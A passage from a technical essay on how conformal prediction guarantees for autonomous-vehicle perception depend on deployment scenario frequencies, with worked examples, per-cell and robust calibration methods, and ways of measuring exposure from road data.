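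The cases she considers hard may also differ from those that are hard for the system. Suppose she considers rain the main difficulty and builds a catalogue with 70 per cent wet days and 10 per cent each of dry days, dry nights and wet nights. Deployment consists of 40 per cent dry days, 35 per cent dry nights, 5 per cent wet days and 20 per cent wet nights. With the r_k from the table, miscoverage is 7.0 per cent in the catalogue and about 8.1 per cent in deployment. The catalogue understates miscoverage even though it looks very cautious, with rain in 80 per cent of its cases compared with 25 per cent in deployment. This is because the system performs fairly well on wet days but badly on wet nights, and the catalogue has too few wet nights.

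The list of scenarios may omit the features that make a scene hard. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that how easily a monitor recognises an unsafe scene can depend on the size, distance and colour of the obstacles. A list built around weather and lighting would include none of these. Barber and colleagues similarly conclude, in general terms, that without further assumptions, whether to expect too much or too little coverage "cannot be determined in advance". In their example, coverage drops if outcomes become more variable after calibration and rises if they become less variable.

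Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which tries to expose as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how reliable the system will be in use. Oversampling hard cases makes debug testing more efficient, but assessment testing has to count them in proportion to how often they occur in use. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) accordingly lists test sets hand-picked for difficulty among the situations in which exchangeability can fail.

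A conservative bound can restrict the vehicle more than the target requires. Under the exponential assumption used earlier, the office worker's vehicle would need a threshold of about 1.1 metres to reach the 10 per cent target on that worker's trips. The equal-share catalogue sets the threshold at 1.8 metres, so the intervals are two-thirds wider than necessary, and a planner that avoids the whole interval has less room to drive.

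### Giving every cell the same share

Equal shares describe a fleet that spends equal time in every cell, which few fleets do, so they are not a neutral choice when the deployment frequencies are unknown. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, study a model in which calibration and deployment differ only in the shares p_k and q_k of K groups. They note that setting every q_k to 1/K targets the average of the groups' coverage. That average is a legitimate target for a developer who wants to report how the system does in a typical cell.

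The result also depends on how the developer defines the cells. If she divides dry days into morning, midday and afternoon, each with a miscoverage of 1 per cent, there are six cells and the equal-share average falls from 10 to 7 per cent. If she instead divides wet nights into light rain (20 per cent) and heavy rain (40 per cent), there are five cells and the average rises to 14 per cent. Neither change affects the vehicle or the road. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one of them.

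### Using data recorded on the road

Recordings of real traffic are more likely than a staged catalogue to have the right frequencies, because each cell appears in them as often as the recording vehicle encountered it. Those frequencies will match deployment only if the recording was unselective and was made on the roads and at the times the system will run.

Many recordings fail the first condition. A fleet that saves footage only when something interesting happens, as in Nuro's scene pipeline, fails it because ordinary driving is left out of the log. The second condition is easy to break without noticing. A shuttle operator might record continuously on the future route from April to September. The log would then cover the right road, with no selection within those months, but it would contain too few dark and wet trips for a service that runs all year.

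An election experiment by Barber and colleagues shows how much the choice of place can affect prediction intervals. They used the 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in the other 1,957 counties. Intervals with a 90 per cent target contained the true value in only 74.3 per cent of those other counties, even though all the data were real and no county was selected for being easy or hard to predict. The result does not isolate the effect of frequencies, because the relation between a county's population and its vote may also differ between regions.

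*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) similarly warns that, in driving data, changes in weather, lighting and sensor conditions between calibration and deployment may violate exchangeability. Its methods performed worse on CODA, a different driving data set, than on data from the same source as the training data. Here too, the types of object may have changed along with their frequencies.

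### A safety bound with an explicit deployment assumption

Developers can state the missing premise openly, as Chang and Ahmed do in their August 2026 paper, *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*. They compute a lower bound on clearance, the distance a vehicle keeps from other road users along its planned path. The planner generates 15 candidate paths for the next four seconds and selects one, and the software predicts the clearance along it. Calibration on past drives shows how much such predictions tend to overstate clearance, and subtracting this correction from a new prediction gives the bound.

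The guarantee assumes that the whole procedure, including the choice of path, is fixed before calibration. It also assumes that the calibration sessions and a fresh session from the "target deployment population" are exchangeable once the same eligibility rules have been applied to both. A session is one drive, which Chang and Ahmed use as the unit because moments within a drive depend on each other.

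Chang and Ahmed used 300 sessions from the nuPlan benchmark, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and divided them at random into 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. They kept only moments with at least one moving road user nearby. The bound therefore applies to a fleet with about a third of its sessions in each city, at moments when another road user is moving nearby. They add that a guarantee for a single city or class of scenario would need exchangeability within that group.

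With a target of 90 per cent, the bound held in 93.3 to 96.7 per cent of the test sessions. This confirms that the calibration works, but it is not evidence for the deployment assumption. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents* points out that random subsets of any fixed data set are exchangeable, regardless of how the data set was assembled. A held-out test would therefore succeed just as well with a catalogue that did not resemble deployment at all.

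Barber and colleagues showed the difference on 3,444 records from the Australian electricity market. When they predicted each record from the earlier ones in the original order, intervals meant to cover 90 per cent of outcomes covered 85.2 per cent. After they shuffled the same records at random, coverage rose to 89.9 per cent. Shuffling kept every record but removed the drift over time that a forecaster would have faced.

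Chang and Ahmed also calibrated each city separately, with 50 sessions per city. The table compares the corrections for two ways of predicting clearance. The nominal method uses a single predicted future, while the tail-based method averages the worst tenth of many predicted futures.

| Calibration data | Correction, nominal | Correction, tail-based |
|---|---|---|
| All three cities | 1.43 m | 0.03 m |
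| Boston | 0.66 m | 0.24 m |
| Pittsburgh | 0.15 m | 0.03 m |
| Singapore | 2.70 m | 0.02 m |

Under the nominal method, the mix of cities matters a great deal. The Singapore correction of 2.70 metres is the 46th smallest of 50 errors, so at least five Singapore sessions had errors that large or larger. The pooled correction of 1.43 metres would have been too small for all of them, so a fleet that drove mainly in Singapore could not rely on it. However, the sample is small, and Chang and Ahmed attribute the size of the Singapore correction to several large errors. They treat the city results as a diagnostic, not a ranking of the cities by difficulty.

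The tail-based corrections differ by only 0.22 metres. When a prediction method already allows for bad outcomes, the calibration has less variation between cities to correct for, so an error in the assumed mix would probably do less harm.

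## Guarantees that need no frequencies, or only limits on them

A developer who doesn't know the deployment frequencies can try to give a guarantee that doesn't depend on them. If miscoverage is at most 10 per cent in each of four cells (dry days, dry nights, wet days and wet nights), it is at most 10 per cent for the office worker, the recovery service and any other mix of these cells. This is the strongest reply to the previous section's argument, and there is a standard method for bounding miscoverage in each cell.

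### A separate threshold for every cell

Group-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates each cell separately. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) presents a four-step version for split conformal prediction.

1. Choose the cells, and a rule that assigns each case to exactly one of them, before looking at the calibration scores.
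2. Sort the calibration cases into their cells. Let n_k be the number in cell k.
3. In each cell, take the ceil((n_k+1)(1-alpha))-th smallest score as that cell's threshold.
4. For a new case, determine its cell and output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold for that cell.

Inside a cell this is ordinary split conformal prediction. A new wet-night case is exchangeable with the wet-night calibration cases, so the prediction set misses the truth with probability at most alpha. Let m_k be this probability in cell k, averaged over possible calibration sets. The claim about mixtures then takes two lines:

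miscoverage in deployment = sum over k of q_k m_k

≤ alpha × (sum over k of q_k) = alpha

The calibration shares p_k do not appear in the bound, so the developer can stage as many wet nights as she likes without distorting it. Bhattacharyya and Barber note that such a guarantee is strictly stronger than one for a single known mix of groups.

In the four-cell example, the common threshold was 1.8 metres. If errors within each cell again follow an exponential distribution, separate thresholds for a 10 per cent target are about 0.9 metres on dry days, 1.3 on dry nights, 1.4 on wet days and 3.4 on wet nights. The intervals become shorter in three cells and nearly twice as long on wet nights. To use separate thresholds, the vehicle must detect which cell it is in while driving. If it can't, the developer can use 3.4 metres everywhere, which still meets the target in every cell but makes the interval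 on dry days almost four times as long as it needs to be.

Cells can also depend on the true answer. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* calibrates a monitor that predicts whether a planned trajectory will cause a collision, with separate corrections for safe and unsafe trajectories. The permitted miss rate among unsafe trajectories then doesn't depend on how common they are. In a driving simulator, with alpha = 0.10 and two base models, the monitor flagged 89.6 and 88.4 per cent of unsafe cases, compared with 70.9 and 66.7 per cent when one correction was used for both labels. However, the separate corrections also raised false alarms on safe trajectories from 15.4 and 11.9 per cent to 51.8 and 44.5 per cent, which would make the monitor hard to use in traffic.

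### How many cases each cell needs

As in the earlier example with eight cases, the threshold is finite only if the rank in step 3 is no larger than the number of cases. The condition (n_k+1)(1-alpha) ≤ n_k rearranges to

n_k ≥ 1/alpha − 1

The table gives the smallest total number of calibration cases for three values of alpha. The last column is for ten parameters with three values each, which form 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells.

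| Alpha | Cases per cell | 4 cells | 32 cells | 59,049 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 36 | 288 | 531,441 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 76 | 608 | 1,121,931 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 396 | 3,168 | 5,845,851 |

This method therefore gives finite thresholds exactly when scenario coverage is full with a minimum count of 1/alpha − 1 per cell, provided that the score counts only cells that reach this minimum. The scenario coverage figure supports the bound for this method, but could not support one for a single common threshold.

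These totals assume that the developer can fill every cell equally. If she relies on road recordings and the rarest cell makes up one case in a thousand, she needs about 99,000 recordings to collect 99 cases of it. She can merge some cells, but frequencies then matter again inside the merged cell. For example, a single threshold for "wet" would hold only for the calibration set's split between wet days and wet nights.

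The minimum of 99 cases is also too small for a stable result. With alpha = 0.01, the threshold is then the largest score in the cell, and the true miscoverage exceeds 2 per cent in about 14 per cent of calibration sets (0.98⁹⁹). Among 32 cells, about four would typically be that bad. The errors largely average out for a fleet that spends equal time in all cells, but not for one that drives mostly in one of those four.

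A developer may prefer 95 per cent confidence that the thresholds she actually computed are good enough, and Vovk gives a binomial condition for this. If the cases are independent draws and the threshold is the largest of n scores, the probability that true miscoverage exceeds 1 per cent is at most 0.99ⁿ. This bound falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. For the statement to hold in all 32 cells at once, she can divide the 5 per cent equally among them, which requires 643 cases per cell, or 20,576 in total.

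### Why the guarantee cannot extend to every input

Wet nights differ from one another, but without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee that the set contains the truth with probability 90 per cent for each exact camera image. Vovk proves a version of a result by Lei and Wasserman for inputs that have zero probability of recurring exactly. A method with a guarantee at every input, for every possible distribution, must give an infinitely long interval at almost all such inputs with probability at least 1-alpha. In classification, each possible answer must be in the set with at least that probability.

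This is because the calibration set almost certainly contains no other case with exactly the same input, so the data can't rule out that outcomes behave differently at that point. An input that does recur is an exception, because the developer can calibrate on its repetitions. Grouping inputs into cells creates such repetitions by treating many different inputs as the same one.

A weaker guarantee is possible, but only with wide intervals. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a guarantee that holds in every group of inputs making up at least a share delta of the population, without fixing the groups in advance. A crude way to get it is to run ordinary conformal prediction at the stricter level alpha × delta. If a group with a share of at least delta had a miss rate above alpha, that group alone would push the overall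 miss rate above alpha × delta. For alpha = 0.05 and delta = 0.1, this means using 99.5 per cent intervals instead of 95 per cent ones. Barber and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, no method can do essentially better than such crude constructions in average interval length.

The difficulty comes from requiring the guarantee for all groups at once. A guarantee is still possible for a fixed partition or for a moderately rich collection of overlapping groups. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small relative to delta times the number of cases, a modified split conformal method gives intervals close to the best of their kind. If it exceeds about twice the number of cases, and the guarantee is defined slightly more strongly, they again find nothing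 better than the crude solution.

So the developer can't avoid depending on frequencies by dividing her cells ever more finely, because they eventually become too small to calibrate. The frequencies of different situations still matter within the cells that are large enough.

### Protection against a chosen family of shifts

The developer can choose which changes in input frequency she wants protection from, as a middle option between one overall guarantee and a guarantee at every input. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, describe each change as a function f that reweights the inputs, making some more frequent and others less. The developer specifies a family of such functions, and the method gives coverage of at least 1-alpha for every non-negative f in the family.

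Gibbs and colleagues replace the single threshold with one that varies with the input. Ordinary split conformal prediction fits a constant to the scores by quantile regression, which penalises each score above the fitted value by 1-alpha per unit and each score below it by alpha per unit. The best constant is then the (1-alpha) quantile. Gibbs and colleagues instead fit a weighted sum of d chosen functions of the input. They include the new case in the fit with a guessed score, so that it is treated like the calibration cases, and keep every answer whose score is at or below the fitted threshold. At the best fit, adding a small multiple of any chosen function f cannot reduce the penalty, so the misses, weighted by f, must balance at the level alpha.

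If the functions indicate membership of groups, the method guarantees coverage in each group, even when groups overlap. A developer with five two-level variables could ask for guarantees in ten groups, such as "night" and "adverse weather", instead of in 32 cells. This needs far less data but protects against fewer changes.

She gives up protection against changes in how weather and time of day combine, as the four-cell example shows. Suppose the four cells have equal shares in the calibration set, and the prediction sets miss the truth in 20 per cent of cases on dry days and wet nights, but never on dry nights or wet days. Miscoverage is then 10 per cent for dry, wet, day and night trips alike, so all four group guarantees hold. The office worker, with 70 per cent dry days and 3 per cent wet nights, would still have a miscoverage of 14.6 per cent. To rule this out, the family must include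 the change in the combinations, not only changes in weather or time of day.

A larger family needs more data. Once d reaches n+1, the fit can pass through every score, and Gibbs and colleagues show that the prediction set then contains every answer. For richer families they add a penalty on complicated thresholds. With the penalty, the guarantee is no longer exact, but their method estimates the coverage that a given shift would produce.

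*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* objects that the family of shifts is typically unknown, and that choosing it requires knowing precisely which shifts to expect. It adds that the prediction sets can be larger, partly because the guarantee is stronger. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the relation between input and true answer stays the same. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) relaxes this assumption by defining groups and shifts over inputs and answers together, but the shift must still belong to a family chosen beforehand.

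### Worst cases under limited knowledge

A developer often knows something about the frequencies without knowing them exactly. She can keep her common threshold and compute the highest deployed miscoverage that her knowledge allows:

maximise the sum over k of q_k r_k, subject to q_k ≥ 0, sum of q_k = 1, and the known limits

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves even for thousands of cells. When the only limits are caps and minimums on single cells, she can solve it by hand. She gives each cell its minimum share and then assigns the rest to the worst cells first, up to their caps. The table uses the miscoverage rates of the four-cell example, which are 1, 4, 5 and 30 per cent.

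| What the developer knows | Dry day | Dry night | Wet day | Wet night | Highest miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Wet nights at most 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 5% | 6.25% |
| Also, dry days at least 50% | 50% | 0% | 45% | 5% | 4.25% |
| Rain on 20% of trips, night on 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 6.8% |

Capping the frequency of a single cell reduces the limit from 30 to 6.25 per cent. In the last row, the worst case is that all the rain falls at night. If the developer could show that rain and darkness are independent, the figure would be about 3.3 per cent.

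Miscoverage stays within the 10 per cent target as long as wet nights make up no more than 20 per cent of cases, whatever the shares of the other three cells. If at least half of cases are dry days, the limit on wet nights rises to 28 per cent. The safety case then needs only a limit like this instead of a full set of frequencies, and an operator could enforce it, for example by suspending the service on some wet nights.

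When there are many cells, a limit on ratios may be more practical than a list of caps. If no cell is more than B times as frequent in deployment as in the catalogue (q_k ≤ B × p_k for every k), deployed miscoverage is at most B times the catalogue's. For the recovery service, wet nights are twice as frequent as in the catalogue and no other cell has a higher ratio, so B = 2 and the limit on deployed miscoverage is 20 per cent, compared with an actual figure of 16.9 per cent.

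All these results treat the r_k as known, but the developer has to estimate them from test cases she did not use to set the threshold. The maximisation tends to select cells with high estimates, and a cell whose estimate is low by chance can make the result too low. She therefore needs upper confidence limits that hold for all cells at once. Vovk cites a standard binomial bound for a single held-out test set, which the developer can apply to each cell with a share of the total error probability.

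Suppose she tests 400 cases in each of the four cells and observes 4, 16, 20 and 120 misses, exactly matching the rates above. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each cell gets an error probability of 1.25 per cent. The upper limits on the miss rates are then about 2.8, 6.8, 8.0 and 35.4 per cent. With the 5 per cent cap on wet nights, the worst case rises from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. If the minimum for dry days also applies, it rises from 4.25 to 6.8 per cent. Both remain below the target, but a large part of each bound now comes from limited testing rather than uncertainty about the frequencies.

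### Allowing for every distribution within a set distance

Another group of methods drops the cells. They assume only that the deployment distribution lies within a given distance of the calibration distribution, and they raise the threshold enough for the worst distribution within that distance. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, a class of measures based on the ratio of two distributions. One member is the chi-squared divergence, which for cells is

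distance = ½ × sum over k of (q_k − p_k)² / p_k

They prove that the worst-case quantile of the scores is an ordinary quantile at a stricter level. That level depends on alpha, the type of divergence and the permitted distance rho, but not on the data. For the chi-squared version, a threshold that covers a share b of the calibration distribution covers at least

b − √(2 × rho × b × (1−b))

of any distribution within distance rho (or zero, if this is negative). The developer chooses b so that this equals 1-alpha, and then calibrates as usual at level b. Small samples need a slight further correction. If the true distance turns out to be larger than rho, coverage declines gradually as the excess grows.

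The recovery service is at a distance of 0.18 from the equal-share catalogue, so a threshold with 90 per cent coverage on the catalogue could have coverage as low as 72 per cent in that deployment. Its actual coverage there is 83.1 per cent. To guarantee 90 per cent in the worst case, the developer must calibrate at b = 0.981. Under the exponential assumption, this gives a threshold of about 3.9 metres, but the recovery service needs only 2.5 metres.

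The 3.9-metre threshold also exceeds the 3.4 metres that would be enough for any mix of the four cells. It is higher because the method protects against more than changes in frequency. The distributions within this distance include some in which the errors on wet nights have grown. The distance also doesn't show whether a new mix is easier or harder. The office worker's easy mix is at a distance of 0.56, three times that of the recovery service, so protection at that distance would require a still higher threshold, even though the office worker's miscoverage is already well below the target.

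Recent methods measure distance in other ways. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes a limit on how far any part of the distribution can move and adds that limit to the threshold. If no error grows by more than 0.3 metres, a threshold of 1.8 metres becomes 2.1 metres. This method suits a slightly dirty lens better than a change in the weather, which makes large errors more common.

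*When Environments Shift* (2026), on safe planning, uses a set of distributions in which every score can move by up to epsilon and a share rho of the cases can change arbitrarily. The method adds epsilon to the threshold and raises the quantile level to account for rho. A change in cell frequencies falls under rho. With alpha = 0.10, the level reaches 100 per cent at rho = 0.10, so no finite threshold can protect against a larger share. For the recovery service, 25 per cent of cases would have to move between cells, which is above this limit.

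### Where the distance would come from

The distance of 0.18 is calculated from the recovery service's frequencies, which the developer doesn't have. If she had them, she could adjust the calibration directly and wouldn't need a distance. A value for rho is a claim about deployment, and it is harder to check than a claim such as "wet nights make up at most 5 per cent of trips".

Cauchois and colleagues propose deriving rho from the calibration data. Their procedure searches for regions of the input space that contain at least a chosen share of the data and have unusually high scores, then sets rho so that coverage holds there too. They argue that future data may well shift as much as the existing data already vary, and call their approach well-motivated but "still heuristic". The method protects a developer whose deployment concentrates on a difficult part of her catalogue, but offers no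 assurance about conditions missing from the catalogue or about how far deployment will shift.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets (2026)* uses earlier tasks to set the distance. It predicts a distance for each task, measures how far the predictions fell short, and uses a conformal threshold on these shortfalls to correct the prediction for the next task. For a vehicle developer, each task could be a town where the system already runs. The method replaces the assumption about frequencies with one about how the company selects its towns, because the guarantee requires the new town to be exchangeable with the earlier ones. A 90 per cent guarantee needs at least nine earlier towns.

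### What remains of the frequency claim

The methods differ in what the safety case must still establish about deployment.

| Method | Claim about frequencies | Assumption about cases inside a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold per cell | None, if the list contains every cell that occurs | Distribution unchanged |
| Chosen family of shifts, built from cells | The change belongs to the family | Distribution unchanged |
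| Worst case under limits | The limits hold | Distribution unchanged |
| Set distance | The total change is within the distance | May change, within the same distance |

The first three methods apply scores from the calibration set to deployment cell by cell so, like Bhattacharyya and Barber's model, they assume that only the groups' shares change. If wet nights are mostly drizzle in the catalogue but mostly heavy rain in deployment, a threshold calibrated on 643 of the catalogue's wet nights can fail even if the developer knows exactly how many wet nights to expect.

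## How deployment frequencies are measured

The worst-case calculations above need upper limits on the frequencies of difficult cells, and reweighting needs q_k for every cell. Both have to come from measurements of exposure, which is how often each condition occurs in the field.

### Rates, shares of time and shares of encounters

Engineers report exposure as a rate (encounters per hour or per kilometre), as a share of driving time, or as a share of encounters. These measures can give very different weights for the same fleet. Suppose a fleet drives for 1,000 hours, at average speeds of 50 kilometres per hour on dry days, 60 on dry nights and 40 in the rain. Its perception system makes one prediction each time the vehicle ahead brakes hard, which happens more often in bad conditions. The last column uses the miscoverage rates from the four-cell example (1, 4, 5 and 30 per cent).

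| | Dry day | Dry night | Wet day | Wet night | Average miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 3.7% |
| Share of kilometres | 60% | 24% | 12% | 4% | 3.4% |
| Hard-braking events per hour | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 | |
| Share of hard-braking events | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8.2% |

Wet nights take up 5 per cent of the hours but account for 20 per cent of the events, because hard braking is six times as frequent then as on dry days. If t_k is the share of time in cell k and λ_k is the rate per hour there, the conversion is

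share of encounters in cell k = t_k λ_k / (sum over j of t_j λ_j)

Each calibration case here is a braking event, so q_k must be a share of braking events, which gives a fleet miscoverage of 8.2 per cent. A developer who worked out q_k from weather archives and driving schedules would be using shares of time and would report 3.7 per cent. Shares of time would be right for a system that makes predictions at a constant rate, such as ten per second.

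Rates also make it possible to calculate the number of misses per hour, which shares alone do not. The fleet has 3,000 events in 1,000 hours and an average miscoverage of 0.082, so its prediction sets miss the truth about once every four hours (3 × 0.082 = 0.25 per hour). If hard braking became twice as common in every cell, the shares and the average miscoverage would stay the same, but the number of misses per hour would double.

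ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive development tools, includes this weighting in its concept for OpenODD, a machine-readable language for describing an ODD. In one use case, a data scientist determines the exposure to a scenario to weight that scenario's results in the overall assessment. The ODD alone does not contain the necessary figures.

### The operational profile in software

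The practice of measuring use before testing comes from software reliability engineering. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) set out a systematic way to determine the operational profile. Musa's later StickyMinds article for testers, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, explains the method and defines the profile as a complete set of operations with their probabilities of occurrence. An operation is a major task, such as processing a fax call.

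One example, adapted from a project at AT&T, is a call-forwarding service with 500 test cases to distribute. Fax calls get 17 per cent of the cases, or 85. The last 75 of these would not raise a scenario coverage score with a minimum count of ten.

Musa reports that occurrence rates are usually not hard to find. An earlier release or a similar system may have usage records, and the business case for a new product normally includes estimates of how often customers will use each function. Developers can also collect field data or, as a last resort, make reasonable estimates. He argues that a profile with errors is still far better than none.

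That argument is convincing when the profile only divides up testing effort, because an error then only wastes some tests. In a safety bound, the error directly changes the claimed figure. In the four-cell example, each percentage point that the developer wrongly assigns to dry days instead of wet nights lowers her estimate of miscoverage by 0.29 points.

Musa's profile also gives frequencies only for each operation as a whole. Within an operation, the tester chooses with equal probability among groups of input values that cause different processing. If nine faxes in ten go to local numbers, and the only two groups are local and long-distance, about half of the 85 fax tests will be long-distance instead of a tenth.

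### Counting encounters on the road

Software can keep a log of the operations it performs, but a vehicle developer has to find the scenarios in sensor data first. At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, did this to give a precise meaning to a United Nations rule for automated lane keeping. The rule forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". They define exposure as the expected number of encounters in one hour of driving:

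E[n_C] = sum over n of n × P(n encounters with category C in one hour)

To estimate a scenario's exposure, software attaches tags with start and end times to each surrounding vehicle and then searches for combinations of tags. A braking scenario occurs when a vehicle has the tags "leading vehicle" and "decelerating" at the same time. A cut-in occurs when a vehicle switches from "no leading vehicle" to "leading vehicle" while changing lanes. The exposure is the number of matches divided by the hours of driving.

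The recordings came from one instrumented car. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a prescribed 50-kilometre route six times, which produced 63 hours of data.

| Scenario category | Encounters | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leading vehicle decelerates | 1,300 | 20.6 |
| Cut-in | 297 | 4.7 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.6 |

If cut-ins occur independently of each other, the 95 per cent interval for their rate is about 4.2 to 5.3 per hour. Converting these figures to rates per kilometre is harder. Twenty drivers each making six trips of 50 kilometres would cover 6,000 kilometres. Covering that distance in 63 hours implies an average speed of 95 kilometres per hour, which is surprisingly fast for a route that includes urban roads, so one of the published numbers may be wrong.

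The interval covers only chance variation in the counts. De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that the data come from the conditions the ODD specifies. They note that all the driving was on one route, in daytime and good weather, so a substantially different ODD would require further arguments. Of the four cells, the study measured only dry days.

Matching the ODD is not quite enough either. A test car that drives the route at ten in the morning and a shuttle that drives it in the rush hour both satisfy "this route, daytime, good weather", but they will probably encounter different numbers of cut-ins. (An automated vehicle may also provoke a different number of cut-ins from a human driver.)

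Frequencies become much less certain towards the extremes of a parameter. De Gelder and Op den Camp call a scenario reasonably foreseeable if its parameters fall within a range that traffic exceeds only at some low rate, such as once in 100 hours. They calculated this range in two ways from the same 1,300 braking scenarios. Fitting a smooth density to all the data gave a deceleration limit of 5.41 metres per second squared. Fitting a tail curve from extreme value theory to the highest tenth of the decelerations gave a limit of 3.36. Part of the difference arises because the first range also limits speed.

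De Gelder and Op den Camp advise collecting roughly as many hours of data as the average interval between the events of interest. By this rule, 63 hours are too few for an event that happens once every 100 hours, and they acknowledge that the estimate may be imprecise.

### Crash records and naturalistic records

Crash records are an attractive source of frequencies because they cover whole countries over many years. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) compares ten years of US police crash reports with naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people driving in ordinary traffic. The naturalistic data came from SHRP 2, a study that equipped the vehicles of more than 3,500 participants with cameras, radar and other sensors and recorded about 34 million miles of complete trips. Ali and colleagues looked for turns at intersections in both sources.

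| Source | Share that are turns at intersections | Turns per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 13.3% | 0.15 |
| Vehicles in non-fatal police-reported crashes | 27.3% | 89 |
| Crashes in SHRP 2 | 19.4% | 914 |
| Near-crashes in SHRP 2 | 12.7% | 2,430 |

A search of all the SHRP 2 driving also found over 2.1 million ordinary turns, or about 6 million per 100 million miles.

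None of the percentages is the share of turns in driving. They are shares among crashes or near-crashes, so they combine how often drivers turn with how dangerous turning is, and they vary with severity. For a given cell,

share among crashes ∝ q_k × crash risk in cell k

Suppose human drivers are twice as likely to crash on a dry night or a wet day as on a dry day, and six times as likely on a wet night. On trips like the office worker's, wet nights would account for 3 per cent of trips but about 13 per cent of crashes. A developer who used the crash shares as q_k would calculate a miscoverage of 6.0 per cent instead of 2.8. To recover q_k, she would have to divide the crash shares by the crash risk in each cell, but she can't estimate that risk without already knowing q_k.

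Ali and colleagues estimated national mileage by multiplying the number of registered vehicles of each age by the average annual mileage for that age. This gives the total mileage used for the rates in the table, but no breakdown by weather or time of day.

SHRP 2 comes closer to measuring q_k directly. Besides the crashes, its researchers sampled about 32,000 stretches of driving at random, and analysts labelled the road, traffic and environmental conditions in each. Since each stretch has all of these labels, the sample shows how often conditions occur together, such as rain at night. A cell that makes up one stretch in a thousand would appear about 32 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly a third. However, the sample leaves out standing traffic because it includes only driving above 5 miles per hour, and it covers only private drivers at six US sites between 2010 and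 2013. Ali and colleagues weighted their SHRP 2 crash rates to match the demographics of the national population, which corrects for who was driving but not for where they drove or the weather they drove in.

The sources also define the scenario differently. For police-reported crashes, Ali and colleagues counted driveways as junctions and accepted a case if any selected vehicle was turning. For ordinary driving, an algorithm searched for turns by the instrumented vehicle where the digital map showed at least three road segments meeting. It found one turn every 16 miles, which seems low for everyday driving, so the definition may have excluded many turns. The units differ too, since the police figures are counts of vehicles and the SHRP 2 figures are counts of crashes. A ratio of numbers from two sources can therefore reflect the definitions as much as the traffic. Ali and colleagues urge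 care because the measures "estimate different things".

### Cells that never appear in the log

A cell with no cases in a field log may still occur in deployment. If its true frequency is q, the probability that m independent cases all miss it is (1−q)^m. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

A log of 300 trips without a wet night shows that wet nights make up at most about 1 per cent of trips. For an hourly rate, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of hours observed. A scenario that never occurred in TNO's 63 hours could still occur as often as once every 21 hours on the same route.

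Sometimes a loose limit is enough. In the four-cell example, miscoverage stays within 10 per cent if wet nights make up at most 20 per cent of cases, and 14 independent trips without a wet night are enough to show this (0.8¹⁴ = 0.044). But 14 trips on consecutive evenings in a dry fortnight are not independent. They amount to little more than one observation of the weather and provide almost no evidence of how often nights are wet in November. The m in the formula has to be the number of independent cases, which can be far smaller than the number of trips.

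The limit can also be far above the true value. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated 10,000 encounters in which a modelled human driver approached a slower vehicle. None ended in a collision, which puts the limit at 3 in 10,000. When they concentrated the simulations on the most critical encounters and weighted the results to correct for this, they estimated about 2.6 collisions in a million encounters (standard error 2.1 in a million), roughly a hundredth of the limit. They could do this because users of a simulator choose the scenarios, whereas a test fleet on public roads has to wait for critical encounters to occur.

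The 3/m limit holds for a cell, or a group of cells, that the developer chose before looking at the log. It does not hold for whatever group of cells turns out to be empty. Each of 5,000 rare cells may be negligible alone, while together they make up a tenth of all driving. The Good–Turing estimate deals with their combined probability:

probability that the next case falls in an unseen cell ≈ (number of cells seen exactly once) / m

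If we remove one case from the log, its cell disappears only if no other case falls in it. The share of cases that are alone in their cells is therefore the share that would have been new to the rest of the log, and it is a good estimate of the chance that the next case will fall in a cell that isn't in the log yet.

If 40 cells appear exactly once among 1,600 recorded cases, about 2.5 per cent of future cases will fall in cells that are not in the log. If the calibration set also lacks those cells, their miscoverage is unknown and could add as much as 2.5 percentage points to the miscoverage rate in deployment. Dividing the domain more finely increases the number of cells seen once, which raises the estimate.

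The Good–Turing estimate can be too optimistic in a small log. The office worker's 100 trips have 70, 15, 12 and 3 cases in the four cells. No cell has exactly one case, so the estimate is zero. Yet if 1 per cent of trips took place in snow, 37 per cent of 100-trip logs would include no snow trips. The method also depends on someone noticing that a case is new. A search for three combinations of tags can't return a fourth kind of scenario, however often it occurs.

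### Separate totals and combinations

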